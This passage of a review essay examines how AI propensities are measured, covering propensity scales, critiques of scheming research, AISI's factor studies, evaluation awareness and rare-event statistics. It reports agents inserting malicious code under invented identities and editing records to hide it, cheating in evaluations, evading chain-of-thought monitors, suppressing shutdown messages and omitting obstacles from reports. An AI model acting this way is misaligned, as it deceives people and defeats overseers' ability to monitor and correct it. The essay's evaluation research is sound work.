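Here the formula gives a perfectly neutral model (θ = 0) only about a 90% chance of success, less than it gives a mildly risk-seeking model. This is odd, because a neutral model on this scale is one that chooses the option worth most on average. The chance of success peaks in the wrong place because the formula always puts the peak halfway between the limits.

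To estimate θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote scoring guides for four propensities and had GPT-4.1 use them to assign limits to about 250 easy questions for each. They recorded which questions a model got right and calculated the θ that made those results most likely. Keeping the questions easy reduces the influence of ability.

As a check, they instructed 12 models to adopt different levels of each trait, from −3 to 3, and compared the instructed level with the estimate. The correlation was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and trait. Failures included a correlation of only 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron on introversion and an estimate of −13.68 ± 393 for o1. The high correlations show that the scale detects instructed changes in behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it captures how a model behaves by default.

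A tougher test is whether propensities help predict results on other tasks. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right, first using only the abilities each question required, and then adding the question's propensity limits. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

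The researchers tested the classifier on 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided. Adding the limits for *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge, raised the classifier's average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.689 for models instructed to be neutral. The researchers then used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service entrance exams. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, propensity limits added 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. When it trained and predicted on questions from the same six benchmarks, they added only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

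It is encouraging that the larger gain came on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful, but that gain is small. The classifier's inputs, as the paper describes them, were all labels of the *questions* and did not include the estimated θ. The experiment therefore shows that the labels help predict where a model will fail. It does not show how well a θ measured on one benchmark predicts behaviour on another, although the abstract says that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks.

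Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism, which is closely connected with manipulation. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a trait, and GPT-5.1 judged each question's limits without seeing the intended ones. The two sets of limits matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A question that is off by one level may still separate the wrong pair of levels, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Exact matches ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

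This check compared two labels for each question but did not measure any model's propensities, as Romero and colleagues state. They add that there is no ground truth for the correct limits. The battery still needs to be tested on actual models.

Even a well-tested battery would not measure harm directly, because the formula predicts only success at a task. A tester could define "success" as treating users honestly, since Romero and colleagues describe the limits more broadly, as the range in which a model shows the desired behaviour. But a model can hardly manipulate people too little, so only the upper limit on manipulation would matter and the hill shape would add nothing.

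## Whether the measurements can be trusted

Much of the research on harmful propensities concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

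Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, make four objections to the scheming research:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.
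- **It often lacks hypotheses and control conditions.** In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform. The results are compatible with the dull hypothesis that models follow instructions.
- **Its theory is weak.** Researchers don't agree on what would count as evidence of scheming. A model that receives orders both to finish its maths problems and to shut down may waver between them. It might waver in the same way between two desserts, and nobody would call that dangerous.
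- **Its conclusions are exaggerated.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming" when the results don't justify such language.

They add that these objections don't apply to every study, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

One clear instance can establish that a model is *able* to deceive, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has a propensity to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and we can only tell which from a pattern of calls. Some researchers would reply that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is catastrophic, which is a fair defence of using them as warnings.

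Voudouris and colleagues reject red-teaming as a measure of propensity for a similar reason. Its results can't show whether a model would misbehave in many situations or only under contrived provocation.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

The most thorough response came from AISI itself in April 2026. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples. They preregistered the study, committing to their research questions in advance. Järviniemi had co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

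The researchers counted *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. In one environment, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about AI.

They independently varied 12 features of each environment, with a few exceptions where a feature didn't fit. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve a goal. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. A logistic regression then estimated the effect of each factor:

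log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is the baseline for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor F. The effects act on the odds, p / (1 − p). Doubling the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, and one of 33% to about 50%.

Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in the rate of a behavior because the absolute rate depends heavily on how the testers built the scenario. Suppose a model interferes with its shutdown in 30% of runs. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be crafted well enough to get almost any behavior from the model. If the rate stays at 30% when the testers remove the threat of shutdown, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

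Even a comparison of this kind can mislead if the testers adjusted the scenario until it produced misbehaviour, a problem called *circular analysis*. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and runs each version 50 times. The model's true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in every version, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 6% or more by luck. If the tester keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%. The threat will then appear to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect.

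Järviniemi and colleagues faced this danger because they had to revise their first environments, which typically produced no misbehaviour. They tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, to avoid favouring the combinations they expected to matter. This should make the comparisons between factors fairer, but the results still come from environments built to bring out misbehaviour.

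Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. For most of the 17 models with conclusive data, the strategic share was between 30% and 70%. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the split is somewhat arbitrary, because choosing different factors might have changed it.

The individual factors are more informative. A stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. They had the expected effect in 92% of the combinations of model and environment where the effect was statistically significant. Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully pursuing outcomes, and may have been responding to the more striking parts of the story. But the cues about whether an action would work were also subtler than the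 passages about conflict, which often ran to several paragraphs.

Some of the misbehaviour also has an innocent explanation. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification instead. Asking counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but it may have been ordinary caution.

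The study improves on anecdotes and answers the objection about controls well. It only partly answers the objection about theory, since Järviniemi and colleagues concede that they have no explicit model of how the systems make decisions. They also say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings, which is what the EU Code's external validity requirement is about.

### Models that recognise a test

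*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts propensity tests more than capability tests. Capability tests are meant to measure the model's best effort, which it can usually still give when it recognises the test. Sandbagging is the main exception, but even then one clear success is enough to establish the capability. A propensity test is meant to show what the model does when nobody is testing it, and no single good answer can establish that. In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, signs of a test are part of the context π, so a curve measured with those signs present may be a poor guide to behaviour without them.

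The term "evaluation awareness" can be an exaggeration. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show a model knows when it is being tested, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the Claude 4.5 models did this most often.

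A goal conflict made such remarks more frequent, at most doubling the odds. It therefore made the scenario look more like a test as well as strengthening the incentive to misbehave. The study underestimates the effect of goal conflict if suspicious models behave better, and overestimates it if they misbehave because the scenario looks fictional.

Newer models make the problem worse. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Yet it scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the similar scores as a step backward, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

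His conclusion is plausible, but the tests still found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A bad result is still informative when the model may recognise the test, though a good one deserves less trust than it used to.

### Rare behaviour

Even if models behaved in tests exactly as they do in use, a model with good results could still cause a lot of harm. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. So 1,000 trials without misbehaviour rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only rates above about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a tester would need about 30,000 trials without misbehaviour to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

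In the hypothetical company's million conversations, the model attempted manipulation about once in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would miss this about nine times out of ten. But if the model attempts manipulation only when it earns a commission, and does so in 1 in 10 of those conversations, then 30 trials with a commission at stake would catch at least one attempt about 96% of the time. Knowing which incentives matter can therefore help far more than a larger sample, but testers first have to think of the commission as a possible trigger.

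A score of zero on a test for harmful behaviour does not show that the true rate is zero. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement on the test, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

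### What models did unprompted

Some misbehaviour appears in tests designed to measure something else. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

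In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody designed this test to provoke deception, so one of the main criticisms of the scheming research doesn't apply to it. The conditions were still unusual, because AISI had allowed open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and given no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents' behaviour reflected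 a belief that the situation was fictional.

The figure of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is not a reliable estimate of how often such agents attack strangers, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried it at least some of the time, without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. The counts are lower limits because the automated monitor may have missed cases.

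More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. They also often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought.

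Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. A model that finds the answer online may seem to have solved a hard problem, so testers must check how it behaved before judging what it can do.

### Whether a propensity belongs to a model or to a setting

Most tests examine one agent at a time, so they may miss problems that involve several agents, as when agents reused another agent's accounts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads between agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid also instructed them not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

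When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Before they had any cheating to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Seeing a teammate's cheat might make an agent more willing to cheat, or it might just show the agent how. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only the label on the code. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. The label didn't make the cheat any harder to copy, so willingness must have played a part. But 68% is still very high, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, so showing agents how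 to cheat probably contributed too.

On the dispositional account, the propensity still belongs to the model, and the 7% and the 94% are two points on one curve for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 has a different curve. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though by the earlier calculation that result still allows a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. A test of lone agents would have found little difference between the two models, because gpt-5.6-luna rarely cheats when alone.

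Rankings of models may not carry over from one setting to another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different versions of the models, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to call one developer's models more honest in general.

The influence of a bad example also seems to depend on how much of the earlier conversation the agent can still see. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The models' weights, the internal numbers set by training, stayed the same throughout. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty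 test, so it is still unclear whether deception or manipulation would spread in the same way.
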